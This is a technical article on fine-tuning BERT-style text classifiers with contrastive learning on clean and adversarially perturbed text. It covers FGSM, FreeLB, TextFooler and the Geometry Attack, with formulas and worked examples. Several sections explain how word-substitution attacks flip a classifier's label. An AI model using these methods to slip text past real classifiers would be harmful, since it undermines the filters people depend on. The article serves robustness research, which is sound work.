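# Contrastive learning on clean and adversarial text for fine-tuning robust classifiers

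## What the method does and what it builds on

Contrastive learning on clean and adversarial text is a way of fine-tuning text classifiers, programs that sort writing into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Training pairs each text with a slightly altered copy that is hard for the classifier. The network learns to give the two nearly the same internal representation and to keep both far from those of other texts. Researchers developed the technique mostly in 2021, both to improve accuracy on ordinary text and to resist people who reword a text to get it past a classifier. Papers do not always distinguish these two purposes.

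Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) show in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that replacing a few words with synonyms can change a classifier's output. An LSTM, an older type of neural network, labelled the film review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" as negative. When they changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", the label flipped to positive. BERT, the pretrained language model behind most of the work described here, fails in the same way. In one test, it had to judge whether a sentence follows from a caption about a child with wet hair holding a beach ball. Its answer changed when "The child is at the beach" became "The youngster is at the shore".

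In its basic form, the method uses such a pair in two ways. It trains the classifier to label both versions of the review negative. It also adjusts the network so that the altered review's vector lies close to the original's and farther from those of the other reviews in the same training batch. The last layer of the classifier receives only a review's vector, so if the two versions have identical vectors, they must get the same label.

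### How a BERT-style classifier learns its task

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns a text into vectors. Google researchers first trained it on unlabelled text, largely by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the network predict them from the words on both sides. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding one output layer is enough to adapt the pretrained network to a new task. This adaptation is called fine-tuning. *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training* (Pan, Hang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard fine-tuning procedure before modifying it.

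A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front. Each token has an embedding, which is a row of numbers in a large table called the embedding matrix. The encoder passes the embeddings through its layers, each of which updates the vector at every position using the vectors at all the others, and outputs one vector per token. The [CLS] vector doesn't correspond to any particular word, and the classifier uses it as the sentence representation, *h*, which stands for the whole text. The smaller standard version of BERT has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, and its *h* has 768 numbers.

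The output layer multiplies *h* by a matrix *W* with one row $w_c$ for each class. That gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_c \cdot h)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{c'} \cdot h)}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p$ averaged over the batch, where $p is the predicted probability of the correct class. If a review scores 2.0 for negative and 0.5 for positive, the probabilities are about 0.82 and 0.18. The loss is then 0.20 if the review is negative and 1.70 if it is positive, and the larger loss produces a larger correction to the network. The correction changes *W* and every parameter of the encoder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes the same design, with class probabilities computed from the [CLS] vector in a single pass through the network.

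Cross-entropy on the training texts constrains the classifier only at those texts, so it doesn't directly limit how far *h* can move when a word changes.

### Adversarial examples, and why text is awkward

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to raise a model's loss. The idea comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced models' vulnerability to these inputs to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose a unit computes the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of *n* pixels, and every pixel is shifted by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average absolute value *m*, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for an image even though each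 pixel barely changes. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss, rather than the weights, gives the direction in which to shift each pixel.

One such step made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues then used adversarial training, which means training on clean and altered images together, with the correct labels for both. The error on altered digits fell to 17.9%. In a smaller network of the same type, the error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Both benefits, robustness to altered inputs and better accuracy on clean ones, carried over to later work on text.

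Adversarial training on images makes small changes to pixel values, but this method cannot be applied directly to words. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out that one-hot word encodings cannot be changed by infinitesimal amounts. They instead add a small gradient-based vector to the word embeddings, which are continuous. The result of this embedding-space perturbation is generally not the embedding of any word, so it does not correspond to any actual text.

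The other way is to search through real words instead of taking small steps. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, deletes a text's words one at a time to find those that most influence the classifier's score. It then tries near-synonyms in their place until the label flips. It needs only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients, so an outsider could run it. This kind of word-substitution attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 94.2% to 12.5% on news topics.

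Those flips are real errors only if the altered text still deserves its original label. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of sampled film reviews and 85% of sampled caption pairs. Most of the flips are therefore classifier errors, though in a minority the attack may well have changed the text's meaning.

### Two things called robustness

The two kinds of change go with two different aims, and papers use the word "robust" for both.

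Miyato and colleagues reasoned that an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer and that a perturbed embedding matches no word, so their training was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They offered it only as regularisation, a way to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A classifier whose output stays steady in a small region around each training text should do better on new, unperturbed text. Pan and colleagues explicitly adopt this position and judge their method by its accuracy on ordinary test sets.

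Defence against real rewording is a different goal and is tested differently. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) criticise work on embedding-space perturbations for either ignoring resistance to attack or checking it only on a fixed collection of adversarial texts, which is easier than facing an attack that adapts to the model. They make their training copies by replacing actual words, and they test the finished classifier against four word-substitution attacks. Replacing words can damage the text, however. In one news item, insurance underwriters who "pleaded guilty" to misdemeanors become insurance agents who "testified guilty" to violations. The topic label still fits, but the English is worse and some of the meaning is lost.

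*Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder* (Qiu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) discusses defending against attacks, but its method trains against perturbations to embeddings, which a person submitting text to a deployed classifier cannot make.

Robustness to small changes in embedding space may partly carry over to rewording. Replacing a word with a synonym also moves the input in embedding space, and a classifier whose predictions are stable over a wide enough region would be stable at the synonym too. But training covers only a small region, and a word substitution can move the input much farther, in a direction not covered by training. A gain on clean text is therefore not evidence of resistance to rewording, and readers need to check which kind of change a paper tested when it reports robustness.

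### Contrastive learning, and the value of a hard view

The method adds a second loss to adversarial training, taken from a technique for learning without labels. Most of the text papers start from SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) presented in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. SimCLR takes a batch of *N* images and randomly alters each one twice, for instance by making two different crops with distorted colours. The two views of one image form a positive pair, and the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives, so a batch of 32 images gives each view 62 negatives. For each view, the network must pick out its partner from all the other views. The loss falls as the view's vector moves closer to its partner's and further from those of its negatives.

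The loss includes negatives because, if it only pulled partners together, the network could minimize it by giving every input the same vector, which would make inputs impossible to tell apart.

The way the views differ strongly affects what the network learns. Random crops alone make the task too easy. Chen and colleagues suspected that because crops of one image tend to share a distribution of colours, the network can match them by colour and learn little about what they depict. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. When the researchers raised the strength of the distortion from one eighth to full, the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the learned vectors rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained in the ordinary way with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%.

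Good random alterations are hard to find for text. Deleting a word or translating a sentence into another language and back can change its meaning, as Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Simple Contrastive Representation Adversarial Learning for NLP Tasks*. Short sentences are especially vulnerable. An adversarial copy can avoid this problem because its maker controls the size of the change and can apply it where it has the most effect. Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) had already argued in *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* that, for images, if a model learns more from harder pairs, one should look for the alteration that raises the loss most, which is an adversarial example.

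Training on random changes of the same size helps much less than training on adversarial ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a random step barely changes the loss. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, the network misclassified at least 86.2% of adversarial images after training on random pixel noise of the same maximum size, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues repeated the comparison on film reviews, and every adversarial variant beat every random one. Both sets of experiments used labels and no contrastive loss. Meng and colleagues made a more direct comparison using contrastive training, and found that BERT resisted attacks better after training with adversarial word swaps than after the same training with back-translated copies.

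Qiu and colleagues argue that training on the adversarial copies with only a classification loss makes the final classifier robust but does little for the encoder. Cross-entropy is low once a copy is well on the right side of the boundary between classes, however far it has drifted from the original, whereas a contrastive loss penalizes that drift directly.

Measurements by Meng and colleagues complicate this plausible argument. For 1,000 news texts, they measured the average distance between each text and its adversarial version in the encoder's output. The distance was 2.4 after fine-tuning on clean text and 0.7 after adversarial training with labels and no contrastive stage. Adding contrastive training before the adversarial training left it at 0.7 but increased the average distance to other texts from 4.1 to 4.4. Two of their three other datasets show the same pattern. At least in that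 setup, contrastive training contributed more by moving different texts apart than by moving texts closer to their adversarial versions.

### From images to text

The method combines adversarial training with contrastive learning. Adversarial training goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, and Miyato and colleagues applied it to text in 2016, using LSTM classifiers, two years before BERT. Chen and colleagues cite examples of contrastive learning from as early as 2006; their own SimCLR, the best-known version, simplified the existing methods when it was published in February 2020. Within months, groups working on images had combined the two techniques, and they already differed on whether the purpose was defence or regularisation. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, altered images so that the network would mistake one for another, then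 trained it to match each altered image to its original. They wanted resistance to attack without needing labelled data. Four months later, Ho and Vasconcelos used a closely related procedure but stated that their goal was better representations, not resistance to attack. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) appeared in the same month.

The text papers followed in 2021. Pan and colleagues used the simplest method, combining perturbed embeddings and the SimCLR loss with ordinary fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa, a later encoder of the same type. Qiu and colleagues worked with ALBERT, a relative of BERT, and counted only texts with a different label as negatives. Miao and colleagues proposed one version for labelled data and another for unlabelled data. In the unlabelled version, the contrastive loss guides how the copy is made. Meng and colleagues moved the contrastive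 stage ahead of fine-tuning, so that it needs no labels, and only they used real word substitutions.

*Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP* (Rim, Heo and Choi, 2021) often appears alongside these four and uses much the same loss. It perturbs the embedding of a single word in each sentence, and applies the method to language modelling (predicting the next word) and machine translation. It trains no classifier, so its gains are not evidence about classification.

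## Making the adversarial copy of each example

Researchers can perturb a text's embeddings in any direction, and a single gradient shows which one to use. If they replace words instead, they have to choose from a finite list of candidates.

### One step along the gradient

Write $x$ for the embeddings of a text, strung together into one long vector, $y$ for its label and $L(x, y)$ for the cross-entropy loss. The aim is a perturbation $r$ that makes $L(x + r, y)$ as large as possible without exceeding a size limit $\epsilon$. No formula gives the best $r$ for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss near $x$ with a straight-line approximation:

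$$L(x + r, y) \approx L(x, y) + g \cdot r, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast the loss rises as each number in $x$ increases. Since $L(x, y)$ doesn't depend on $r$, the task reduces to making the sum $g \cdot r = \sum_i g_i r_i$ large.

The solution depends on how one measures the size of $r$. The max norm, $\|r\|_\infty$, is the largest absolute value among the entries of $r$. A cap of $\epsilon$ on this norm lets every entry move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others. Each should therefore go the full distance, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative:

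$$r = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The approximation puts the rise in the loss at $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of $g$. The $l_2$ norm, by contrast, is the ordinary length of a vector. With the length capped, $g \cdot r$ is largest when $r$ points the same way as $g$:

$$r = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The predicted rise is now $\epsilon \|g\|_2$.

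Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, with gradient $g = (0.4, -0.1, 0)$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Under the max norm, $r$ is $(0.001, -0.001, 0)$ and the loss should rise by 0.0004 + 0.0001 = 0.0005. Under the $l_2$ norm, the length of $g$ is about 0.412, so $r$ is about $(0.00097, -0.00024, 0)$ and the loss should rise by about 0.00041. The first two numbers move equally far under the max norm, although the loss is only a quarter as sensitive to the second. Under the $l_2$ norm, the first moves four times as far as the second. The third number doesn't move under either norm because its gradient is zero.

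The same $\epsilon$ allows much larger perturbations under the max norm than under the $l_2$ norm. In the smaller BERT, the embeddings of a 20-token text contain 15,360 numbers. If a max-norm step moves all of them by 0.001, its length is about 0.124, more than a hundred times that of an $l_2$ step with the same $\epsilon$. Pan and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large averaged 0.4 points higher on six language tasks when they used the max norm for every batch than when they picked one of the two norms at random for each batch. If both norms shared one value of $\epsilon$, the much weaker perturbations in the $l_2$ batches could alone explain the gap.

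A network can also make a perturbation of fixed size ineffective by learning embeddings with very large values. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training vocabulary, with words weighted by frequency.

### A sign that papers print both ways

Pan and colleagues aim to maximise the loss and use the same straight-line approximation, but their printed formula has a minus sign, $r = -\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$. Their formula for the $l_2$ norm has one too. In the example above, the first formula gives $(-0.001, 0.001, 0)$, which lowers the loss by 0.0005, so the adversarial copy would be slightly easier to classify than the original.

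Goodfellow and colleagues use a plus sign, as do Miao and colleagues, whose recipe is otherwise nearly identical, for both norms. Miyato and colleagues correctly use a minus sign, because their $g$ is the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$, the log-probability of the correct label. Cross-entropy is the negative of that quantity, so a step that lowers the log-probability raises the loss. Pan and colleagues build on Miyato and colleagues' paper, and may have copied the minus sign without the function it belonged to.

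A minus sign is also correct in a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular wrong label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives formulas for both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack adds the gradient of the loss for the true label, and a targeted one subtracts the gradient of the loss for the target label. Pan and colleagues have no target label, so this can't explain their minus sign.

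The error may be only in the printed formula and not in the code. Anyone reimplementing the method can quickly check the direction of the perturbation by computing the loss on a batch before and after applying it, with dropout turned off. With a small $\epsilon$, the loss should go up almost every time.

### Shifting the whole embedding table

The methods described so far perturb each token in each text separately. Pan and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the embedding matrix and perturb the matrix itself. A row's gradient is the sum of the gradients at all the places in the batch where that token occurs, so every occurrence shifts by the same vector. Rows for tokens absent from the batch have a gradient of zero and do not change.

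Suppose the word "long" appears in two reviews, and the gradient for one number in its embedding is 0.4 in the first review and −0.1 in the second. Separate perturbations would move that number up in the first review and down in the second, raising both losses. With a shared table, the gradients add up to 0.3, so the number moves up in both reviews and the second becomes slightly easier to classify. To a first approximation, a shared shift cannot raise a batch's total loss more than separate shifts of the same size, and it may leave some texts with copies that are not adversarial. The compromise is greatest for tokens that occur in nearly every text, such as [CLS], the full stop and "the".

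Perturbing the embedding matrix is convenient. The matrix is one of the network's parameters, so ordinary training already computes its gradient. The code only has to add the perturbation $r$ to the matrix, run the batch again and then restore the matrix.

Pan and colleagues compared perturbing the matrix with perturbing individual word embeddings, with the contrastive loss included, on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. BERT-Large averaged 85.2 with the perturbed matrix and 84.6 with perturbed embeddings, and RoBERTa-Large averaged 89.4 and 89.0. One small task accounts for much of each gap. For BERT-Large, more than half comes from CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical (65.8 against 63.3). For RoBERTa-Large, nearly half comes from RTE, where the model judges whether one passage implies another (87.4 against 86.3). Scores on these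 tasks vary a good deal by chance. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large from five random seeds and found standard deviations of 1.7 points on RTE and 1.3 on CoLA. Perturbing the matrix looks at least as good as perturbing individual embeddings, but these averages are too close to show that it is better.

### Several small steps

The straight-line approximation gets worse with distance from $x$. An alternative is to take several short steps and recompute the gradient after each one. The standard procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), spends $K$ forward and backward passes through the network on building a copy and then trains only on the finished one. FreeLB, the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, makes use of the intermediate copies too. A backward pass that yields the gradient for the embeddings also yields the gradient for the network's parameters at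 almost no extra cost, and FreeLB saves it. For each batch, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$ of the token embeddings.
2. Run the perturbed batch forward and backward, and save $1/K$ of the parameter gradient.
3. Move the perturbation a fixed distance $\alpha$ in the direction of the embedding gradient.
4. If the perturbation is now longer than $\epsilon$, shrink it back to length $\epsilon$.
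5. After $K$ rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the network once with the saved gradients.

Steps 3 and 4 together are

$$\delta_t = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_{t-1} + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the shrinking. The network trains on $K$ versions of each text, generally of increasing difficulty, as though the batch were $K$ times larger. The price is $K$ forward and backward passes where ordinary fine-tuning needs one. The "Free" in the name refers only to the saving over PGD.

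Many encoders use dropout during fine-tuning, so a random subset of units is inactive on each pass. If the subset changes between steps, each step increases the loss of a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same subset for all $K$ steps. With three steps on RoBERTa-Large, this raised the median score from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA and from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE.

CARL, the contrastive method of Qiu and colleagues, uses FreeLB to make its copies. They tuned the settings separately for each dataset and chose two steps for short film reviews and three for the other datasets, with step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1. On all four datasets they set $\epsilon$ to 0, which in their notation means no limit on the size of the perturbation. The shrinking in step 4 is therefore skipped, and only the starting point and the number and length of the steps bound the perturbation.

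Their settings also show that a copy's perturbation can be mostly noise. On film reviews, a random start of magnitude 0.6 is followed by two adversarial steps of 0.1 each. On Yelp reviews, a random start of 0.5 is followed by three steps of 0.05. In both cases the random start is larger than all the adversarial steps combined, even though a random direction barely changes the loss. For Yahoo! Answers and AG's News, the settings found by the search have no random start, so the whole perturbation is adversarial.

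It's not clear that the extra steps are worth the added computation. Pan and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large on single-step copies without the contrastive loss and averaged 88.9 on the seven GLUE tasks, the same average they calculated for multi-step PGD from Zhu and colleagues' results. FreeLB averaged 89.4. The figures come from different code with slightly different baselines, so gaps of half a point mean little.

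### Doing without the label

Each of these copies is designed to raise the cross-entropy loss, which can't be computed without the correct label. Miyato and colleagues also describe virtual adversarial training, a variant for unlabelled text. It finds the perturbation that most changes the model's own predicted probabilities, instead of the one that most raises the loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this change, and is zero when two probability distributions match and positive otherwise. The divergence is at its minimum at the unperturbed text, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. The method therefore computes the gradient at a random point very close to the original.

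In their unlabelled version, Miao and colleagues take the gradient from the contrastive loss instead. They run each text through the encoder twice with different dropout and treat the two slightly different vectors as a positive pair. The perturbation is the step in embedding space that makes the pair hardest to match. The same approach works for adversarial copies made of real words.

### The Geometry Attack

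Meng and colleagues replace words using a procedure they call the Geometry Attack, which adapts the attack in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020). The earlier attack finds the nearest point on the boundary between two classes and picks the synonyms that move the text's vector furthest towards it. That boundary exists only once a classifier has learned from labels. Meng and colleagues instead use the direction that raises the contrastive loss, so their attack needs no labels.

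One round of the attack changes one word:

1. Compute $v$, the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to $z$, the vector on which that loss operates. This is the direction in which $z$ should move.
2. Compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to each word's embedding, and choose the word whose gradient is longest. This is the word with the most influence on the loss. For a word that the tokeniser has split, average the gradients of its pieces.
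3. Hide that word and have a pretrained BERT propose up to 25 words for the gap. Discard any whose similarity to the original is below 0.5. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between "counter-fitted" word vectors, which researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the text, encode the result, and measure how far $z$ has moved along $v$. Keep the candidate that moves it furthest.
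5. Repeat with another word.

The filter in step 3 matters because BERT proposes words that fit the gap, and "bad" often fits as well as "good".

The measurement in step 4 is a projection. If candidate $j$ moves the vector by $r_j$, its score is

$$p_j = \frac{r_j \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

Under the same straight-line approximation, the predicted change in the loss is $v \cdot r_j$. This is the score multiplied by the length of $v$, so the highest score means the greatest predicted rise. The Geometry Attack has at most 25 directions to choose from, while FGSM can choose any direction within its size limit. The Geometry Attack's moves are also much larger than FGSM's, so the prediction is less reliable.

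The printed formula has a sign problem here too. Suppose $v$ is $(3, 4)$ and three candidates move $z$ by $(0.5, 0)$, $(0, 0.5)$ and $(-0.6, -0.2)$. Their signed projections onto $v$ are 0.3, 0.4 and −0.52, so the second is the right choice. But Meng and colleagues write the rule as choosing the largest $\|p_j\|$, the size of the projection without its sign, which selects the third candidate and lowers the loss. In an earlier paper, Meng and Wattenhofer compared signed projections and left the word unchanged when even the best candidate moved the vector the wrong way. An implementation should do both.

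Limits on the number of rounds keep the copy recognisable. For contrastive training, the attack changes at most 10 words, or 15 in IMDB's long film reviews. It never changes more than a fifth of the text or the same word twice, so a news item of average length, 44 words, can have at most 8 words changed. In one item about British troops in Iraq, which reported that "the first units of a black watch battlegroup" were due to arrive, the attack changed "battlegroup" to "operation". The item still belongs under world news, though units of an operation is an odd phrase. Meng and colleagues also use the attack for adversarial training with labels, where they replace the contrastive loss with cross-entropy and allow changes to two fifths of the words.

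### SCAT's cheaper generator

*SCAT* (Wu and Yeung, 2023), short for self-supervised contrastive learning via adversarial training, also replaces real words without using labels, but it does not search for the best substitute. Its generator first makes two random versions of each text by replacing about 30% of the words with words drawn at random from the training vocabulary. It computes the contrastive loss between the two versions and ranks the words of the first by the size of their gradients. It then takes the top 30% and uses BERT to generate 48 substitutes for each. It removes antonyms with the help of a synonym dictionary and picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

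In the formula for the random versions, $p$ is the probability of keeping a word, but in the list of settings it is the probability of replacing one, given as 0.3. Using 0.3 in the formula as written would replace 70% of the words instead of 30%.

Even at 30%, about half the words in a finished copy would differ from the original if the random and adversarial replacements fell independently. Wu and Yeung had tried using synonyms to make the two random versions, which preserves the meaning better. But a network trained from scratch on those versions reached only 34.0% accuracy on clean AG's News, compared with 84.6% for random words. They suspect that the synonym versions were so alike that matching them taught the network too little, the same problem SimCLR had with cropped images.

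The random pick saves time but weakens the attack. Against an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, SCAT's generator lowered accuracy on AG's News from 95.3% to 85.0%, while TextFooler lowered it to 16.6%. Support for the gradient ranking is mixed. Wu and Yeung trained BERT with gradient-ranked positions and again with random ones, and the ranked version was more robust to TextFooler but less robust to BERT-Attack, another word-substitution attack.

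### What a copy costs

A single-step perturbation takes little extra computation because the clean training pass has already produced the gradient. Training on the copy adds one more forward and backward pass, which roughly doubles the computation compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Replacing words takes longer. Meng and colleagues timed their Geometry Attack at 0.44 seconds per text on AG's News, against 2.48 seconds for TextFooler. On IMDB, the attacks took 2.02 and 8.69 seconds. Copying all 120,000 AG's News training texts one after another would therefore take about 15 hours with the Geometry Attack and nearly three and a half days with TextFooler. The timings come from graphics cards in use around 2021, so the ratio is a better guide than the absolute times. The Geometry Attack is probably faster largely because it ranks all the words with a single backward pass, while TextFooler has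 to run the classifier again for every word it deletes. The Geometry Attack can also process a whole batch of texts at once.

Speed matters because the copies go out of date as the network learns. Using adversarial training with labels, Meng and colleagues compared making one copy of each text in advance with making new copies for every batch. The Geometry Attack could still flip the classifier's label on 55.3% of the test texts it had labelled correctly after training on the advance copies, compared with 20.7% after training on fresh ones. The fresh copies also gave the network more variety, since each text received a new one on every pass through the data, so staleness may not fully explain the difference.

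SCAT took about six days on one graphics card for 50 passes over AG's News and 10 over DBpedia, a collection of 560,000 encyclopedia entries. This is less than a tenth of a second per text in each pass, including the training itself. Each copy takes little time to make, and the total is long because of the number of passes.

### Choosing between the two routes

Whether making the adversarial copy requires labels depends on which loss supplies the gradient. Both routes have versions with and without labels, so the need for labels isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

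If the aim is better accuracy on ordinary text, embedding-space copies are the natural choice because they are fast to make and the perturbation is small enough that the text should keep its label. Zhu and colleagues also note that a word's meaning depends on its context, so it's hard to know without human judges whether a word substitution has preserved the label.

The case for substituting real words is stronger if the aim is to resist people who reword their texts. Zhu and colleagues call an embedding-space adversary "strictly stronger" than a text-based one because it can make changes that no choice of words would produce. It can move the input in more directions, but not necessarily as far. In one check, they limited perturbations to 1% of the length of the text's embeddings, taken as one vector. For a 44-word text whose word embeddings all have the same length, that is about 0.07 of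 a single word's length. Swapping one word for another at a cosine similarity of 0.5, the loosest match that Meng and colleagues allow, moves the input by a full word length, about 15 times as far. The estimate is rough because Meng and colleagues' filter uses different word vectors from BERT's own, but it suggests that a synonym can lie far outside the region covered in training. Training on real substitutions covers the distances that attackers use, and both Meng and colleagues and Wu and Yeung report that their copies made BERT harder to attack.

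Replacing words can change a text's true label, which makes some training signals wrong. Meng and Wattenhofer asked crowd workers to label 100 altered texts and their originals from each of two datasets. On IMDB film reviews, where the attack had replaced about 3% of the words, the workers' accuracy was 92% on the originals and 90% on the altered texts. On AG's News, where it had replaced about 15%, accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Those altered texts used dictionary synonyms, so the rate of changed labels may differ when BERT proposes the words, but the Geometry Attack can replace a similar share of the words in a news item. When a substitution changes the true label, adversarial training teaches the classifier the wrong label, and the contrastive loss pulls together two texts from different classes.

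How much harm a clumsy synonym does depends on the task. A news item keeps its topic after several such substitutions. In CoLA, however, the labels indicate whether a sentence is grammatical, so a single awkward substitution can make an acceptable sentence unacceptable. The adversarial copy keeps the original label, which is then wrong.

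## The contrastive loss and the choice of negatives

SimCLR's matching task for images extends to texts and their adversarial copies, and its loss is called InfoNCE. Choosing the negatives is difficult because many of them may have the same label as the text being matched.

### InfoNCE for a batch of texts and copies

Take a batch of $N$ clean texts and their $N$ copies. The encoder turns all $2N$ into sentence representations, and a small projection head maps each $h$ to the vector $z$ on which the loss operates. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

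$$s_{ij} = \frac{z_i \cdot z_j}{\|z_i\| \, \|z_j\|}$$

It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Now pick one vector $i$ as the anchor and call its partner $p$. If the anchor is a clean text, the partner is its copy, and the other way round. The anchor's loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

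The sum covers the partner and the $2(N-1)$ negatives, which are all the other texts and their copies. The fraction is a softmax, so it gives the probability the model assigns to the true partner, and the loss is the corresponding cross-entropy. Averaging over all $2N$ anchors gives the contrastive loss for the batch. The temperature $\tau$ was a later addition to InfoNCE, according to *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (2026), and some papers call the version with a temperature NT-Xent.

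Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and there are only two negatives, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to the anchor. At τ = 0.1 the three exponentials are $e^8 \approx 2981$, $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$. The partner's exponential is 99.1% of the total, and the loss is about 0.009. With the same vectors at τ = 0.5, the exponentials are 4.95, 1.82 and 1.49, the partner's share is 60%, and the loss is 0.51.

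Loss values at different temperatures are not comparable. With 62 negatives, a random guess gives a loss of $\log 63 \approx 4.14$ at any temperature. If the partner has a cosine similarity of 1, the maximum, and every negative has a similarity of 0, the loss is 0.003 at τ = 0.1 but 2.24 at τ = 0.5.

Pan and colleagues' printed formula puts the temperature inside the cosine, as $\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j/\tau)$. Dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction, so the temperature cancels and the formula is equivalent to setting τ to 1. This is probably a misplaced bracket, because Pan and colleagues searched over six temperatures, and the printed formula would have given the same loss for all six. Anyone who copies it literally will train at τ = 1, where the loss in the example is 0.77.

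### What the temperature does

The gradients show how the temperature works. Write $P_{ik}$ for the probability that the softmax gives to candidate $k$. The loss is $-s_{ip}/\tau$ plus the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, and differentiating it gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ip}} = -\frac{1 - P_{ip}}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_{ik}} = \frac{P_{ik}}{\tau} \quad \text{for each negative } k$$

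Training lowers the loss by raising the similarity to the partner and lowering the similarity to each negative. The pull on the partner equals the pushes on all the negatives added together, since the probabilities sum to 1. For the example above, the sizes are:

| τ | Loss | Pull on the partner | Push on the negative at 0.3 | Push on the negative at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.025 |
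| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

At τ = 0.1 the loss for this anchor is already near its minimum, so it hardly moves anything, and most of the small push falls on the closer negative. If that negative's similarity rises from 0.3 to 0.9, making it closer to the anchor than the partner is, the push on it jumps from 0.07 to 7.3 at τ = 0.1, but only from 0.44 to 0.97 at τ = 0.5. A low temperature therefore weakens the push in easy cases and strengthens it in hard ones.

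Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out the two extremes. As τ approaches 0, the loss approaches

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\max(s_{\max} - s_{ip},\, 0)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest negative. No other negative matters, and even the closest one matters only if it beats the partner. As τ grows without limit, every negative gets the same push regardless of how close it is.

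Wang and Liu then trained image networks without labels and tested how well a simple classifier could use the resulting vectors. The networks learned nothing useful from the loss for τ near 0. The loss for very large τ gave 74.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 83.3% for ordinary InfoNCE at τ = 0.3. But accuracy rose to 84.8% when they applied the large-τ loss only to each anchor's nearest 4,095 negatives. InfoNCE seems to work because it concentrates on hard negatives, and setting the temperature is one way to do this.

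The choice of temperature is a trade-off between spreading images out and keeping images of the same class together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy was 51.8% at τ = 0.07, 56.4% at 0.3 and 48.3% at 1. A low temperature spreads all the images evenly, including those of the same class, because an anchor's nearest neighbours often belong to its own class. A high temperature keeps each class together but crowds all the images into one region. On CIFAR-10, the average similarity between images of the same class rose from 0.04 at τ = 0.07 to 0.37 at τ = 1.

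The best temperature for these networks, 0.2 or 0.3, may not apply to fine-tuning a classifier. The networks were trained without labels, whereas in fine-tuning, cross-entropy helps to hold a class together while the contrastive loss spreads it out. Pan and colleagues tried nothing above 0.1, and Qiu and colleagues used 0.07.

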